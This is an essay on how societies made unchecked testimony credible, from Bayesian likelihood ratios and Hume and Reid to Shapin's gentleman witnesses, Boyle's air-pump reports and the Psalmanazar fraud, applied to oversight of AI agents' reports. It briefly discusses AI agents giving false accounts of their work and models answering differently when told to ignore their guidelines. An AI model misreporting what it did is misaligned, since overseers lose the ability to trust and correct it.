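# How societies made testimony credible when witnesses could not be checked, and what this offers for the oversight of AI

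## Testimony, forgery and what makes a report believable

Testimony is a statement offered to others as a reason to believe something. It includes evidence given in court, ships' logs, letters from abroad, laboratory notebooks and a friend's account of a match, and most of what anyone knows comes from it. Even scientists depend on it in their laboratory work, as Keith Thomas pointed out in the London Review of Books in 1994. They assume that their materials match the labels, that the reference tables were printed correctly and that their technicians are not playing tricks on them. They could test all of this, but the tests would take up their working lives and would rely on more testimony. John Locke, the 17th-century philosopher whom Thomas quotes, thought that anyone who demanded plain demonstration in ordinary life "would be sure of nothing in this world, but of perishing quickly".

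Much testimony comes from an unchecked witness, a source whose report the hearer cannot compare with the event because it is over, or happened far away or behind a closed door. If false reports are also easy to make, the hearer needs some other reason to believe, and societies have supplied many, including personal honour, oaths, notaries, public registers and audits. Some of these made reports more accurate, while others may only have made people believe them more. The same problem now arises with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and report on what they did. Human oversight, people's ability to know what AI systems do and to correct or stop them, depends heavily on such reports, and their volume is growing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI already writes about 9% of US news articles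 in whole or in part.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady, which requires that the statement actually be evidence for what it says and that the speaker be competent to make it truthfully. Critics reply that a wildly unreliable speaker still testifies, just badly. Their looser definition is more useful for studying forgery because it covers liars, who present statements as evidence when they are not.

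### Origin, integrity and truth

Suppose a merchant in Genoa receives a letter from his agent in Alexandria saying that a storm ruined forty bales of cloth. The handwriting and seal are the agent's, and nobody tampered with the letter on its way. But there was no storm; the agent sold the cloth and kept the money.

Three separate questions apply to this letter, as to any report: who made it (origin), whether anyone has altered it (integrity), and whether what it says is so (truth). The letter is genuine and intact, but it contains a lie. Other combinations are possible. A forger might write in the agent's name and happen to be right about a storm, or a courier might change "forty" to "fourteen" in an honest letter. Studying the wax seal can show the merchant whom to sue, but not whether the letter's claims about the cloth are true. The threat of a suit gives the agent a reason to be careful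 next time, so establishing origin can indirectly help with truth, but only where someone can find and punish the author.

US evidence law has had trouble separating these questions. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces accurate results, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording conflates authentication with reliability. The committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts now treats acknowledged AI output, which may be unreliable in ways that are hard to see, as a separate problem from deepfakes, which are not what they purport to be (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Furman, 2026).

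### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the step from hearing a report to believing it. It is simplest in odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if its content is true, divided by its probability if the content is false. If a hearer thinks there is a 20% chance that a ship has sunk, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the witness reports a sinking 90% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there was none, the ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the hearer's odds by this ratio gives new odds of 4.5, or an 82% chance that the ship has sunk.

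If fakes become so easy to make that a report of a sinking turns up 80% of the time even when the ship is safe, the ratio drops to 90/80, or 1.125. A report then raises belief in a sinking from 20% to only 22%. True reports are as common as before, but they have lost nearly all their value as evidence because identical reports now turn up almost as often when the ship is safe as when it has sunk.

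Small changes to the example show where the leverage lies:

| Case | Report if true | Report if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are costly | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| Witness never misses a sinking | 100% | 5% | 20 | 83% |
| False reports become rarer still | 90% | 1% | 90 | 96% |
| Fakes are cheap | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| Fakes are cheap, but a check stops three-quarters of them and 5% of true reports | 85.5% | 20% | 4.3 | 52% |

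Testimony becomes a great deal more credible when false reports are rarer, or when a check stops most of them before the hearer counts them. A more diligent witness barely improves it. Every device for making testimony credible has to work in one of those two ways. A seal that impresses people without making false reports rarer or easier to detect leads them to trust reports more, though the reports are no more accurate.

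The signs people usually rely on do poorly on that test. According to Thomas, summarising the historian Steven Shapin, 17th-century natural philosophers favoured testimony that was plausible, consistent, prompt and confidently given, and that came from several people or from someone knowledgeable. Nearly all of these signs can mislead, since a liar can rehearse a consistent story and tricksters are practised at seeming confident. A sign raises the likelihood ratio only if liars find it harder to produce than honest witnesses do.

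Generative AI undermines this condition. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that many institutions built their routines around proofs that were informative because they were hard to fabricate. He describes a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which criminals used publicly available footage and voices to fake a group video meeting, and an employee who took it for a meeting with senior colleagues authorised large transfers. A familiar face on a call used to be strong evidence, but it is weaker now, especially as people are poor at spotting synthetic media. Ferrara fears both credulity and a cynicism that rejects true evidence along with false. In the arithmetic, the credulous hearer keeps using the 5% figure after the true rate has risen to 80%, and ends up 82% confident when 22% is right. A hearer who uses the new figure is being reasonable, but will also doubt honest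 witnesses more.

### Hume and Reid on trusting what others say

The example assumed that the hearer knows both rates. With a real witness, someone has to find those rates, or the hearer has to judge the report without them. Two 18th-century Scottish philosophers gave opposing accounts of how this is done.

David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but he thought trust in testimony had to be earned from experience. Modern followers of Hume, called reductionists, hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. The best argument for this requirement is that it guards against gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry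 that, without the requirement, a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger simply for lack of any reason to doubt.

The standard objection is that nobody can meet the requirement for testimony as a whole. To check that Alice generally tells the truth, I ask Bill, and to check Bill, I ask Carly. Eventually I either return to Alice or keep needing someone new. Elizabeth Fricker and others have therefore proposed a local version, in which the hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. For example, I may believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because the last few times he said so, I visited and saw the dog. The local version avoids this problem but still seems too strict in some cases. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions appears justified in believing the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger, and a three-year-old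 has no record of her parents' accuracy to consult.

Thomas Reid made trust the default, and his best argument compares testimony with perception. People rely on their eyes without first proving that eyes are reliable, and he thought they were entitled to rely on one another's word for the same reason. He held that nature or God has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe what they hear, and some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. In its current form, the view is that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe a speaker unless there is some standing reason for doubt. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add that the hearer must stay on the lookout for such reasons. Jennifer Lackey objects with an imagined case in which aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, reporting that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The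 finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, yet believing it would be irrational.

Hume's demand for evidence from experience is hard to satisfy when a witness cannot be checked, because the experience has to come from other occasions when someone could check. That is why so many of the devices involve keeping records. Reid's default of trusting testimony is easier to satisfy but more fragile, because it rests on facts about human nature and weakens wherever lying is easy and rewarding. It also offers little guidance on sources that are not human. The alien notebook, which is fluent but whose author's habits are unknown, is about as close as the older literature came to a chatbot. In that case, the reductionists seem to be right that the hearer needs evidence of reliability first.

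### Whether an AI output is testimony or an instrument reading

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes a mere source of information from an informant. A thermometer is a mere source, so we check its calibration but not its honesty. An informant is a speaker whom we challenge, whose retractions we accept and whose sincerity we weigh. The paper argues for counting AI outputs as testimony on the grounds that people already treat conversational systems as informants, and that doing so carries commitments whatever the systems are underneath.

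Most philosophers of testimony have said that only persons can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three reasons for this view. A machine has no intention to tell anyone anything. Nobody can assess it as a rational and responsible agent. People can rely on it but not trust it in the full sense, because it can disappoint them but not betray them. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls a recorded station announcement "fake testimony", though she grants that a passenger who learns it is automatic has no less reason to believe it. An abstract for the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) applies the same label to Siri and ChatGPT.

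Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that machines cannot assert or testify, so their outputs give no reason for belief until a human being vouches for them. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defend the claim with reasons and to behave accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave does not really mean what she says. In their view, only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment, and nobody can hold a machine responsible because punishment and remorse make no sense in its case. *AI assertion* also makes sanctions a condition of asserting, and it requires that the outputs have the function of describing something.

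The weak point in Sparrow and Flenady's argument is their comparison of AI outputs to a parrot's squawks. The parrot is Brandom's example, and it has learned to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a listener may infer from a reliable squawk that something red is there. A reliable parrot's squawk has a high likelihood ratio. No one answers for the squawk, but that is a problem of responsibility more than of evidence. They also allow that a person can vouch for a machine without understanding how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it prove reliable over time.

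Several recent writers set aside the metaphysics. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states a proposition, reaches the hearer with no other human directly involved and seems like human speech. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much and proposes that we reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers when the question is what they do for us. For instance, we can compare two competing AI systems by track record, agreement and bias, as we would two human experts. Bell expects the method to fail when the answer depends on what the source is like inside.

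Courts have to settle the matter, and the two answers have appeared there as rival proposals. Furman's committee compares AI output to an expert's opinion. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, but the committee doubts it can apply here, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee's draft Rule 707 would instead require proof of reliable methods, reliably applied, much as for a laboratory instrument. Jeffrey Bellin proposes widening the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, according to an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). A police officer could then not testify that ChatGPT had named the culprit, just as the officer could not repeat a neighbour's gossip, unless the statement met the tests for admitting hearsay. The committee held back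 its draft in May 2026, and any such rule is now more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

Whether we call an AI's output testimony or an instrument reading matters little for deciding how far to believe it, since a likelihood ratio applies to both. But the comparison with instruments is misleading about how far a test result generalizes. A thermometer that reads correctly at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly read correctly at 25. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) stresses that generative systems may do very well on one task and unexpectedly badly on a closely related one, in equally confident prose. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about untested tasks than it would be for a thermometer at untested temperatures.

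### How an AI source differs from a human witness

Anyone who holds a model's files can copy it and ask it the same question a thousand times in different words, and unlike a human witness, it won't remember the earlier interviews. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) illustrates how the answers can vary. When users ask language models whether they are conscious, the models usually output a denial, but they may output the opposite when told to ignore their guidelines. When asked for a diary, they often describe a human lifestyle. Answers that change with the phrasing are weak evidence about the fact in question. Consistent answers are better evidence, but the copies all have the same training and can repeat the same mistakes.

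Researchers can also partly examine what produces a model's answer. Šekrst traced the denial of consciousness back through training and found the formula almost absent from the large body of text that models first learn from, but common in the small, hand-picked set of example dialogues used later. No court could trace a witness's statement back to the teaching that produced it. Šekrst's finding affects the likelihood ratio, because if training would produce the denial whether or not it is true, the denial is no evidence either way. But Bell notes that engineers can explain how training shapes a network and still be unable to recover the rules it uses in a particular case.

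Finally, an AI system has no body to imprison and no standing of its own to lose. Honour and oaths were supposed to deter lying by making the liar suffer for it. When the source is an AI system, only the people and companies behind it can suffer the consequences, and Sparrow and Flenady doubt that it is fair to hold people responsible for claims they could do little to verify.

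## Personal honour as a guarantee: the gentleman witness

A gentleman in 17th-century England could lose his standing among other gentlemen if he was caught lying, and they treated this risk as a reason to believe him. Steven Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994) bases its account of early experimental science on this practice. Shapin uses "truth" to mean claims that a group accepts (Bogen, 1996, *Social History of Truth*), so his book is mainly about why people believed reports. There is much less evidence on whether honour made the reports accurate.

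### Independence, honour and the seven maxims

Scientists hold most of their knowledge "by courtesy", a phrase of Steven Shapin's quoted in History News Network's *Steven Shapin on the Trust Inherent in Science*. The founders of the Royal Society, England's first major scientific society, suggested otherwise with their motto, *Nullius in verba*, or "on no man's word". But nobody in London could produce arctic cold in a laboratory or go and measure an iceberg, so the Fellows had to judge people before they could judge their reports. Christianity Today's *A Social History of Truth* (1996) quotes Shapin's description of this as "the ineradicable role of people-knowing in the making of thing-knowing".

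They already had a model of a reliable person in the gentleman. According to an online chapter-by-chapter summary of *A Social History of Truth*, England had about 16,000 gentlemen in 1600, in a population of four million, and even the poorest of them had at least thirty times a labourer's income. Most lived on rents, so no employer or customer could put pressure on them. Other people's circumstances gave them reasons to distort the truth. A promise made under duress did not bind, and by the same reasoning a servant's word might reflect only what his master wanted. In Shapin's account, contemporaries thought that merchants lied for profit and that foreigners were insincere. They also thought that the common people observed badly and could not risk having opinions of their own, and that women depended on men.

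A gentleman also had his honour to protect. If someone called him a liar, known as "giving him the lie", he usually responded with a challenge to a duel. To prevent such accusations, gentlemen avoided flat contradiction and stated their opinions modestly. Shapin argues that natural philosophers, the scientists of the day, carried these manners into their own debates, accepting one another's reports of fact and disagreeing diffidently about theory. His chief example is Robert Boyle, the leading English experimenter of the period and one of the country's richest men. Boyle held no Church office, and he thought this made his defences of Christianity more credible.

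The signs of good testimony that natural philosophers relied on, such as consistency and confidence, belong to a list of seven maxims that Shapin finds in the writing of the period. As Thomas, in the London Review of Books, points out, all but the last were open to objection:

| Believe testimony that is | Objection |
|---|---|
| plausible | The truth can be surprising |
| multiple | Many people can share an error |
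| consistent | A liar can prepare a consistent story |
| immediate | It may take time to sort out what happened |
| from a knowledgeable or skilled source | Experts can share a professional bias |
| given in a manner that inspires confidence | Tricksters are confident, and honest people hesitate |
| from a source of known integrity and disinterestedness | None generally accepted |

Locke's story about the King of Siam shows why the last maxim mattered. A Dutch ambassador was entertaining the king with accounts of Holland, but when he said that its rivers could freeze hard enough to carry an elephant, the king decided he was a liar. The king had never seen ice, so he had good reason to find this implausible, and only confidence in the ambassador himself could have persuaded him that it was true. Shapin thinks gentlemanly honour gave people that kind of confidence in scientific testimony.

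### Whether honour made lying a bad bargain

Suppose a liar gains G from a lie, would lose H if exposed, and has a probability p of being exposed. His expected loss exceeds his gain when p × H is greater than G. For an unchecked witness p is very small, so H has to be very large to deter him. If G is 10 and H is 400, a 3% chance of exposure is enough, since the expected loss is 12. A gentleman was supposed to have little to gain from lying because he was wealthy, and a great deal to lose because exposure would damage his honour.

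But duelling also affected p, the chance of exposure. Anyone who exposed a gentleman might have to fight him, so a sensible person kept his doubts to himself. If that fear lowers p from 3% to 2%, the expected loss from lying falls to 8, which is less than the gain. Shapin writes that people "almost never gainsaid" the factual testimony of gentleman-philosophers in public. This could be because gentlemen were honest or because nobody dared to contradict them.

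H may also have been smaller than the theory needs. A disgraced gentleman kept his rents, as the chapter-by-chapter summary notes, so the financial independence that removed his motive to lie also protected him from the consequences. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, collects evidence that contemporaries had doubts too. Montaigne thought lying was his countrymen's most common vice, and suspected that they took such offence at being accused of it because taking offence relieved them of some of the guilt. Boyle's father, who rose from penniless adventurer to earl, was "never known to deliver one truth", according to a fellow earl.

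### Icebergs, divers and a comet

Boyle used experiments on the buoyancy of ice to work out roughly how much of a floating block should stand above the water. Travellers described icebergs that stood far higher than that. He accepted both the theory and the travellers' reports, suggesting that the icebergs might be resting on the seabed, might contain large air cavities or might be floating in unusually cold or salty water, and he asked for more observations.

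Boyle treated a group of deep-sea divers differently. They said they had felt no extra weight under water, although hydrostatics, the theory of pressure in fluids, implied that deep water should press hard on anything in it. Boyle set their report aside in favour of that of a mathematician who had lowered pewter bottles into the sea and found their sides crushed when they came up. In Shapin's view, Boyle found a way to believe the travellers because they had a gentleman's authority, and he made no such effort for "vulgar" divers.

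However, the bottles provide a simpler explanation. Bogen points out that a submerged bottle is a better gauge of water pressure than a diver's sensations, however honestly reported. Glass bottles imploded at 40 fathoms, or about 73 metres, where the pressure is around eight times that at the surface. The divers may well have been truthful, because water presses on a body evenly from all sides and flesh hardly compresses, so a diver feels the pressure mainly in the ears. Their testimony, though decent evidence of what divers feel, was poor evidence of water pressure. Boyle had no similar measurement from the Arctic to set against the travellers' testimony. Hydrostatics survived in both cases, and two cases are too few to show whether the divers' testimony was rejected because of their rank or because of the bottles.

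A dispute over the comet of 1664–65 shows how good manners could help settle a disagreement without discrediting a witness. Johannes Hevelius, a brewer and astronomer in Danzig, and Adrien Auzout, in Paris, disagreed about the comet's position and path. Neither fully met the standard of a gentleman, but both had powerful friends in the Royal Society, which wanted to keep receiving their data. The Society sided with Auzout, concluding that the comet had not passed where Hevelius put it. But it protected Hevelius's good name by adding that it did not question his account of what he had seen, and that he might have seen a different comet.

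Shapin attributes this to the etiquette of polite conversation. Bogen replies that it was reasonable anyway to propose a second comet, because a single comet would have had to move in a physically improbable way to fit both Hevelius's path and the later sightings. Both can be right, since astronomy better explains where the Society placed the comet, while etiquette better explains how it treated Hevelius. That treatment kept a productive observer sending in reports.

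### Boyle's assistants and other people who did not count

The code gave the Fellows little reason to believe most of the people who made the observations. When Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, reported seeing vast numbers of tiny animals in pond water through his microscope, he had eight respected local men endorse the claim, mostly clergymen and lawyers with no technical expertise. They could vouch for his honesty but were poorly placed to judge whether he was misinterpreting what he saw. Robert Hooke, the Society's curator of experiments, later managed to see the animals himself, which was much better evidence.

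Boyle's laboratory in Pall Mall relied on paid assistants. Shapin estimates that two to six worked there on a busy day, and historians know the names of only two. They built the apparatus, ran experiments, and sometimes wrote the narratives and supplied part of the interpretation. Boyle thought himself too delicate for the cold, so he sent a servant to stand outside and report whether heated water froze faster than unheated water. He also let his assistants handle the materials that might explode.

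Boyle published the results under his own name, so readers thought they had the word of a rich and disinterested gentleman when they often had an employee's, passed on by someone who had not been watching. When an experiment failed, Boyle could blame a clumsy assistant, whose account nobody had to treat with tact. Readers could not find out which assistant had made an observation or whether he had been reliable before, and the assistants' own explanations of failures rarely appeared in print. Bogen suggests that the arrangement may still have worked tolerably well, because the assistants' working conditions discouraged lying and much of what they reported was hard for anyone with normal eyesight to get wrong. If so, the accuracy of these reports depended much more on supervision and simple tasks than on Boyle's honour.

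Some people at the time thought that people of low rank made better witnesses than gentlemen. Montaigne preferred a "simple, rough fellow" as a witness to events in the New World, because he thought clever men bend a story to fit their views. Wintroub notes that Boyle himself sought information from shepherds, ploughmen and smiths. Boyle's contemporaries did not count women as credible witnesses, because they thought women incapable of acting without men's guidance.

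### The critics and Shapin's answer

Thomas doubts that people in Stuart England regarded gentlemen as uniquely truthful. Writers of the time associated honesty with simple people as often as with grand ones, and courtiers had a reputation for flattery. *We Beg to Differ*, a thesis chapter on Shapin's work, reports Kathleen Whalen's related objection that the gentry were far from disinterested and earned credibility by working on practical problems, most of them economic.

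The legal historian Barbara Shapiro proposes a different origin for the practice. *Matters of Fact* (Gallagher 2002) recounts her argument that the modern idea of a fact came from English courts, where judges settled matters of law and juries settled matters of fact, such as whether the defendant had committed a particular act, and when and where. The idea then spread to history, travel writing and natural philosophy. On this view, the Royal Society inherited a method for judging witnesses that never restricted credibility to gentlemen, because courts had to hear whoever had seen the crime. Shapiro allows that natural philosophers changed the method, partly to avoid the open conflict of the courtroom. It may be, then, that the criteria for judging witnesses came from the law and the politeness came from the gentry.

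John Schuster and Alan Taylor think Shapin overlooked the role of theory. In *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'*, Schuster argues that Boyle accepted or rejected reports according to whether they fitted hydrostatics and his own view that matter consists of small moving particles, and that the talk of trustworthy witnesses came afterwards, as a way of presenting those judgements. Schuster also asks which gentlemen people were supposed to believe, since gentlemen disagreed about church government, the constitution and nature itself.

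Schuster's best evidence is a project on metals that the Society began in 1679. Hooke held that some liquids and metals penetrate one another when mixed, so that the mixture takes up less room than its ingredients did. He melted copper and tin together in front of the Fellows, and the result was denser than the average of the two, as he had predicted. But a mixture of tin and lead came out less dense than his theory allowed. Hooke said that such a result would challenge Archimedes, and the Fellows let him disregard it without anyone questioning a gentleman's word. Schuster adds that the Society routinely repeated and witnessed experiments before accepting them, which it would hardly have needed to do if honour were enough.

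Mordechai Feingold, writing in the journal *Isis*, accused Shapin of mishandling the historical evidence. Wintroub describes the exchanges in *Isis* as vitriolic but short-lived, and says the book's favourable reception outlasted them.

Shapin partly answers these critics in his book. He claims only that experimental philosophy emerged "partly" from gentlemanly conversation, and he presents the maxims as rough guides that people combined using common sense. The maxims include plausibility and skill, so his account allows a theory like hydrostatics to count against a witness. He also argues that people cannot judge things without judging people, because so much of what they use to test a new report came from earlier reports. Schuster accepts that trust is essential to any social interaction. But the critics have the better case on whether rank decided what entered science. Thomas finds that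 the book's overall claim goes further than "partly" allows, and the disputes over divers and metals can be explained without rank.

### George Psalmanazar in London

In 1703 a young Frenchman arrived in London claiming to be a native of Formosa, now Taiwan. He called himself George Psalmanazar, and his real name is unknown. By the standards Shapin describes, he should not have been believed, since he was a foreigner who told wild stories and had no land or family. But William Innes, a British army chaplain who had baptised him in the Netherlands, vouched for him to the Bishop of London.

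Innes knew that the story was false. According to Psalmanazar's posthumous memoirs, Innes had asked him to translate a passage of Cicero into Formosan, then pretended to lose the translation and asked for another. The two versions differed so much that Innes realised he was making the language up, and then helped him to do it better. In 1704 Psalmanazar published a description of Formosa that included an invented alphabet and the claim that 18,000 boys were sacrificed there every year. He made it a rule never to take back anything he had said, however absurd, so his story had the consistency that the maxims recommended.

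Fellows of the Royal Society questioned Psalmanazar. A Jesuit who had lived in China, Jean de Fontaney, contradicted his claim that Formosa belonged to Japan. The astronomer Edmond Halley is said to have asked whether the sun ever shone straight down the chimneys there, as it should in the tropics. Psalmanazar said it did not, because Formosan chimneys were crooked. His book still reached a second edition within a year, and Innes was promoted.

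The honour of his backers made Psalmanazar more believable, but it did not make his account more accurate. The bishop had integrity but knew nothing about Formosa, and Innes knew the truth but profited by hiding it. The doubts came from people who could compare the story with outside knowledge. One fraud cannot show how often honour failed, but it supports a worry that Wintroub finds throughout the period, that people could learn gentlemanly behaviour from courtesy books and use it to pass as gentlemen.

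### Who could stand behind an AI's report

A company that develops an AI system risks its reputation if its claims about the system turn out to be false. But it also sells the system, so it has much to gain from a false claim, and Shapin's gentlemen would have distrusted it as they did merchants. A better guarantor is a named individual, such as an engineer or outside expert, who signs a statement that an AI agent did what it reported. Shapin suggests that specialists still work in groups of a dozen or twenty who know one another personally, where a false statement could end a career. The gentry were financially independent, but they punished challenges to their word. The signer's guarantee is stronger if their pay does not depend on what they report and colleagues can challenge the statement without suffering for it.

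The signer also has to know whether the report is true. Someone who signs 200 agent reports in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and is in roughly the same position as the bishop. The reader knows from the signature whom to blame, but signing stops few false reports, so it barely changes the likelihood ratio. People who sign for AI work can also take the credit when it goes well and blame the machine when it does not, as Boyle did with his assistants. It would help if they had to state which parts they had checked themselves and which they were passing on, and if "the system made a mistake" did not excuse them.

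Very little of the mechanism applies to the AI system itself. The system has no independent income and works under instructions from its developer and its user, so by 17th-century standards it is about as dependent as a witness can be. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that gives false reports. This may improve later reports, but it deters the model only if training has given it some stake in not being retrained or withdrawn, and a reader cannot assume that it has.

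Honour was partly a person's own commitment to a code, and developers can try to train something similar into a model. They may succeed, but a reader cannot tell from a single report. Boyle's modest, careful tone helped readers trust him, but a language model can produce that tone whether or not its report is true. A system's good reputation may also have been earned by a different model, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

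## Virtual witnessing: reports that let readers picture the event

From 1660, Robert Boyle published accounts of his experiments so full that readers could imagine standing beside the apparatus, even though few men in England were more trusted. Steven Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, named this effect "virtual witnessing" and defined it as creating so clear an image of an experiment in the reader's mind that the reader need neither see it nor repeat it. AI agents now write detailed accounts of their own work, and people often accept these too without having watched the work.

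### A costly pump that leaked

Boyle's early experiments depended on an air-pump that Robert Hooke largely built for him in 1658–59. It drew air out of a glass globe that held about thirty quarts, enough room for a mouse or a small instrument. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), describes how it worked. A tap connected the globe to a brass cylinder below. With the tap closed, the operator cranked a piston to the top of the cylinder and drew it back down. He then opened the tap, and some of the air in the globe spread into the cylinder. He closed the tap again, removed a small valve and forced the piston back up, which pushed that air outside. Each round took more force than the one before.

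Air leaked back into Boyle's air pump. He sealed the lid with a cement that was probably olive oil boiled with lead oxide, poured salad oil around the piston, and mended cracked glass with a paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water. His conclusions depended on keeping the leaks small, because leftover air might explain a result that he attributed to its absence.

Most natural philosophers could not afford an air pump. Shapin could trace only about half a dozen in the decade after its invention, in London, Oxford, The Hague, Paris and perhaps Cambridge and Halifax. Owning one did not guarantee success. Boyle admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only "one or two engines that were brought to be fit to work", and of one or two new experiments by their owners. Little had changed by the mid-1670s, when he warned that anyone who tried to repeat his trials would find it "no easy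 task".

Boyle held that something only one person had seen was not yet an established fact, so he looked for more witnesses in three ways. First, he performed trials in company. The Royal Society had the pump brought to its meeting rooms, and Hooke drew up a procedure by which some of those present would sign the register. In the trial Boyle had most looked forward to, he enclosed a barometer and watched the mercury fall as the air came out. He named three mathematicians who had been there, John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren. Second, he published instructions, often as letters to a nephew, so that others could repeat the work. A reader who managed this no longer had to rely on testimony, but hardly anyone did. Boyle therefore depended mostly on his third method, the written account, which could reach any number of readers.

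### How Boyle wrote for readers who were not there

Boyle admitted in *New Experiments Physicomechanical, Touching the Air* that the work was "far more prolix than becomes a Letter", but the length was deliberate. He wanted the full detail to help people repeat the trials and to keep readers from distrusting results that were new. He also wanted people who had never used an air pump to understand each experiment clearly enough to reason from it. He even piled clause upon clause in his sentences so that readers could take in the circumstances all at once, as an onlooker would.

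The pictures also helped readers imagine the experiments. Engravings were expensive, but Boyle paid for a realistic image of his own air-pump, with shadows and cut-away parts, instead of making do with a simple diagram of how such pumps work. Another engraving showed a mouse lying dead in the pump's globe. When the engraver misplaced some of the figures in a later book, Boyle apologised to his readers.

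Other features of Boyle's reports were meant to show his character. He reported failed trials and admitted that the pump leaked, which suggested that he was not hiding inconvenient evidence. He also hoped that reporting failures would reassure beginners whose own trials went wrong. He said that he had avoided studying the systems of Descartes, Gassendi and even Bacon closely, so that nobody would suspect him of wanting a particular result. He avoided ornament and compared a florid style to painting the eye-glass of a telescope.

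He was equally careful about how certain he sounded. When he discussed causes he wrote "perhaps" and "it is not improbable", but he was willing to "speak confidently and positively of very few things, except of matters of fact". On the page he left "a conspicuous interval" between what had happened in an experiment and his explanation of it. A reader could then accept the result and reject the explanation, which is a good reason for scientists to keep the two apart today.

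All this helps explain why people believed Boyle, and some of it probably made his reports more accurate too. Anyone with a working pump could follow his instructions and catch a mistake, and an author who regularly prints his failures will find it harder to pass off one lucky trial as typical. But the author still decides which failures to print, and Shapin points out that no account can include every circumstance that might have affected the outcome. Modesty and plain prose are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a dishonest author can imitate them.

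### Hobbes's objections and the water that would not fall

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the whole enterprise in his *Dialogus physicus* (1661). He thought that the globe was always full, whatever Boyle did with the piston, and he denied that a crowd of learned witnesses could make a conclusion certain. He also thought that the trials were not really public. In a passage transcribed in Whiki's *Hobbes, Dialogus physicus*, he compared the experimenters to people "who deal in exotic animals, which are not to be seen without payment". His deepest complaint was about their method. In a passage that opens Adams's *Natural Philosophy, Geometry, and Deduction in the Hobbes-Boyle Debate*, he granted that the experimenters were ingenious but demanded that they explain causes through the study of motion, which he considered the noblest part of geometry.

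Boyle made a point of staying polite in his reply, and he reprinted nearly all of Hobbes's dialogue so that nobody could accuse him of misrepresenting it. He answered that Hobbes had not denied any of the results and had added none of his own. Boyle used "vacuum" to mean a space "almost totally devoid of air", so a small leak, or some finer substance that passed through glass, would not refute him.

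Boyle had the better argument about the value of experiments, since people can establish that the mercury fell without knowing why. But Hobbes was right that few people could get in to watch. He also identified a real weakness of written reports, since nobody can tell from a description whether a pump is sound.

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens soon ran into this trouble. When Boyle and Hooke stood a tube of water in the globe and pumped out the air, the water fell, as it should if air pressure had been holding it up. Huygens tried this in The Hague in 1661 with water he had first cleared of air, and the water stayed up. This "anomalous suspension" meant that either something other than air pressure was supporting the water or Huygens's pump leaked. Boyle blamed a leak, writing that he did not question Huygens's reasoning, only "the staunchness of his pump". He was just as courteous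 about Huygens's criticisms of his book, calling them few and "judicious" in a letter printed in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IV. Correspondance 1662-1663*.

Letters and diagrams had not settled the matter, but the English accepted that the effect was real after Huygens travelled to London in 1663 and the water stayed up in an English pump too. The Royal Society's archive has a one-page entry titled *An experiment of Christian Huygens 'touching the Suspension of Water'*, dated 8 July 1663. The usual explanation today is that water without dissolved air clings to itself and to the glass until a bubble breaks the column. Both men had honestly reported what they saw, but a reader of the two accounts could not have known which pump to trust.

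Shapin and Schaffer add that nobody in these years built a working pump from the written description without help from someone who had seen one. They conclude from such episodes that the validity of experimental findings depends on the scientific culture that produces them. That conclusion has been controversial, as shown by the title of the University of Oxford's *Historians of Science David Wootton and Michael Hunter review the controversial book*. The narrower point about pumps doesn't depend on it. Boyle's prose was about as detailed as scientific prose has ever been, but it still left out things that people had to learn by being around the machine.

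### When detail costs nothing to invent

Detail, like any other sign of good testimony, is evidence that a report is true only as long as liars find it harder to produce than honest witnesses do. Boyle's method relied on this difficulty, since someone who had never worked an air-pump would not have known that it needed salad oil.

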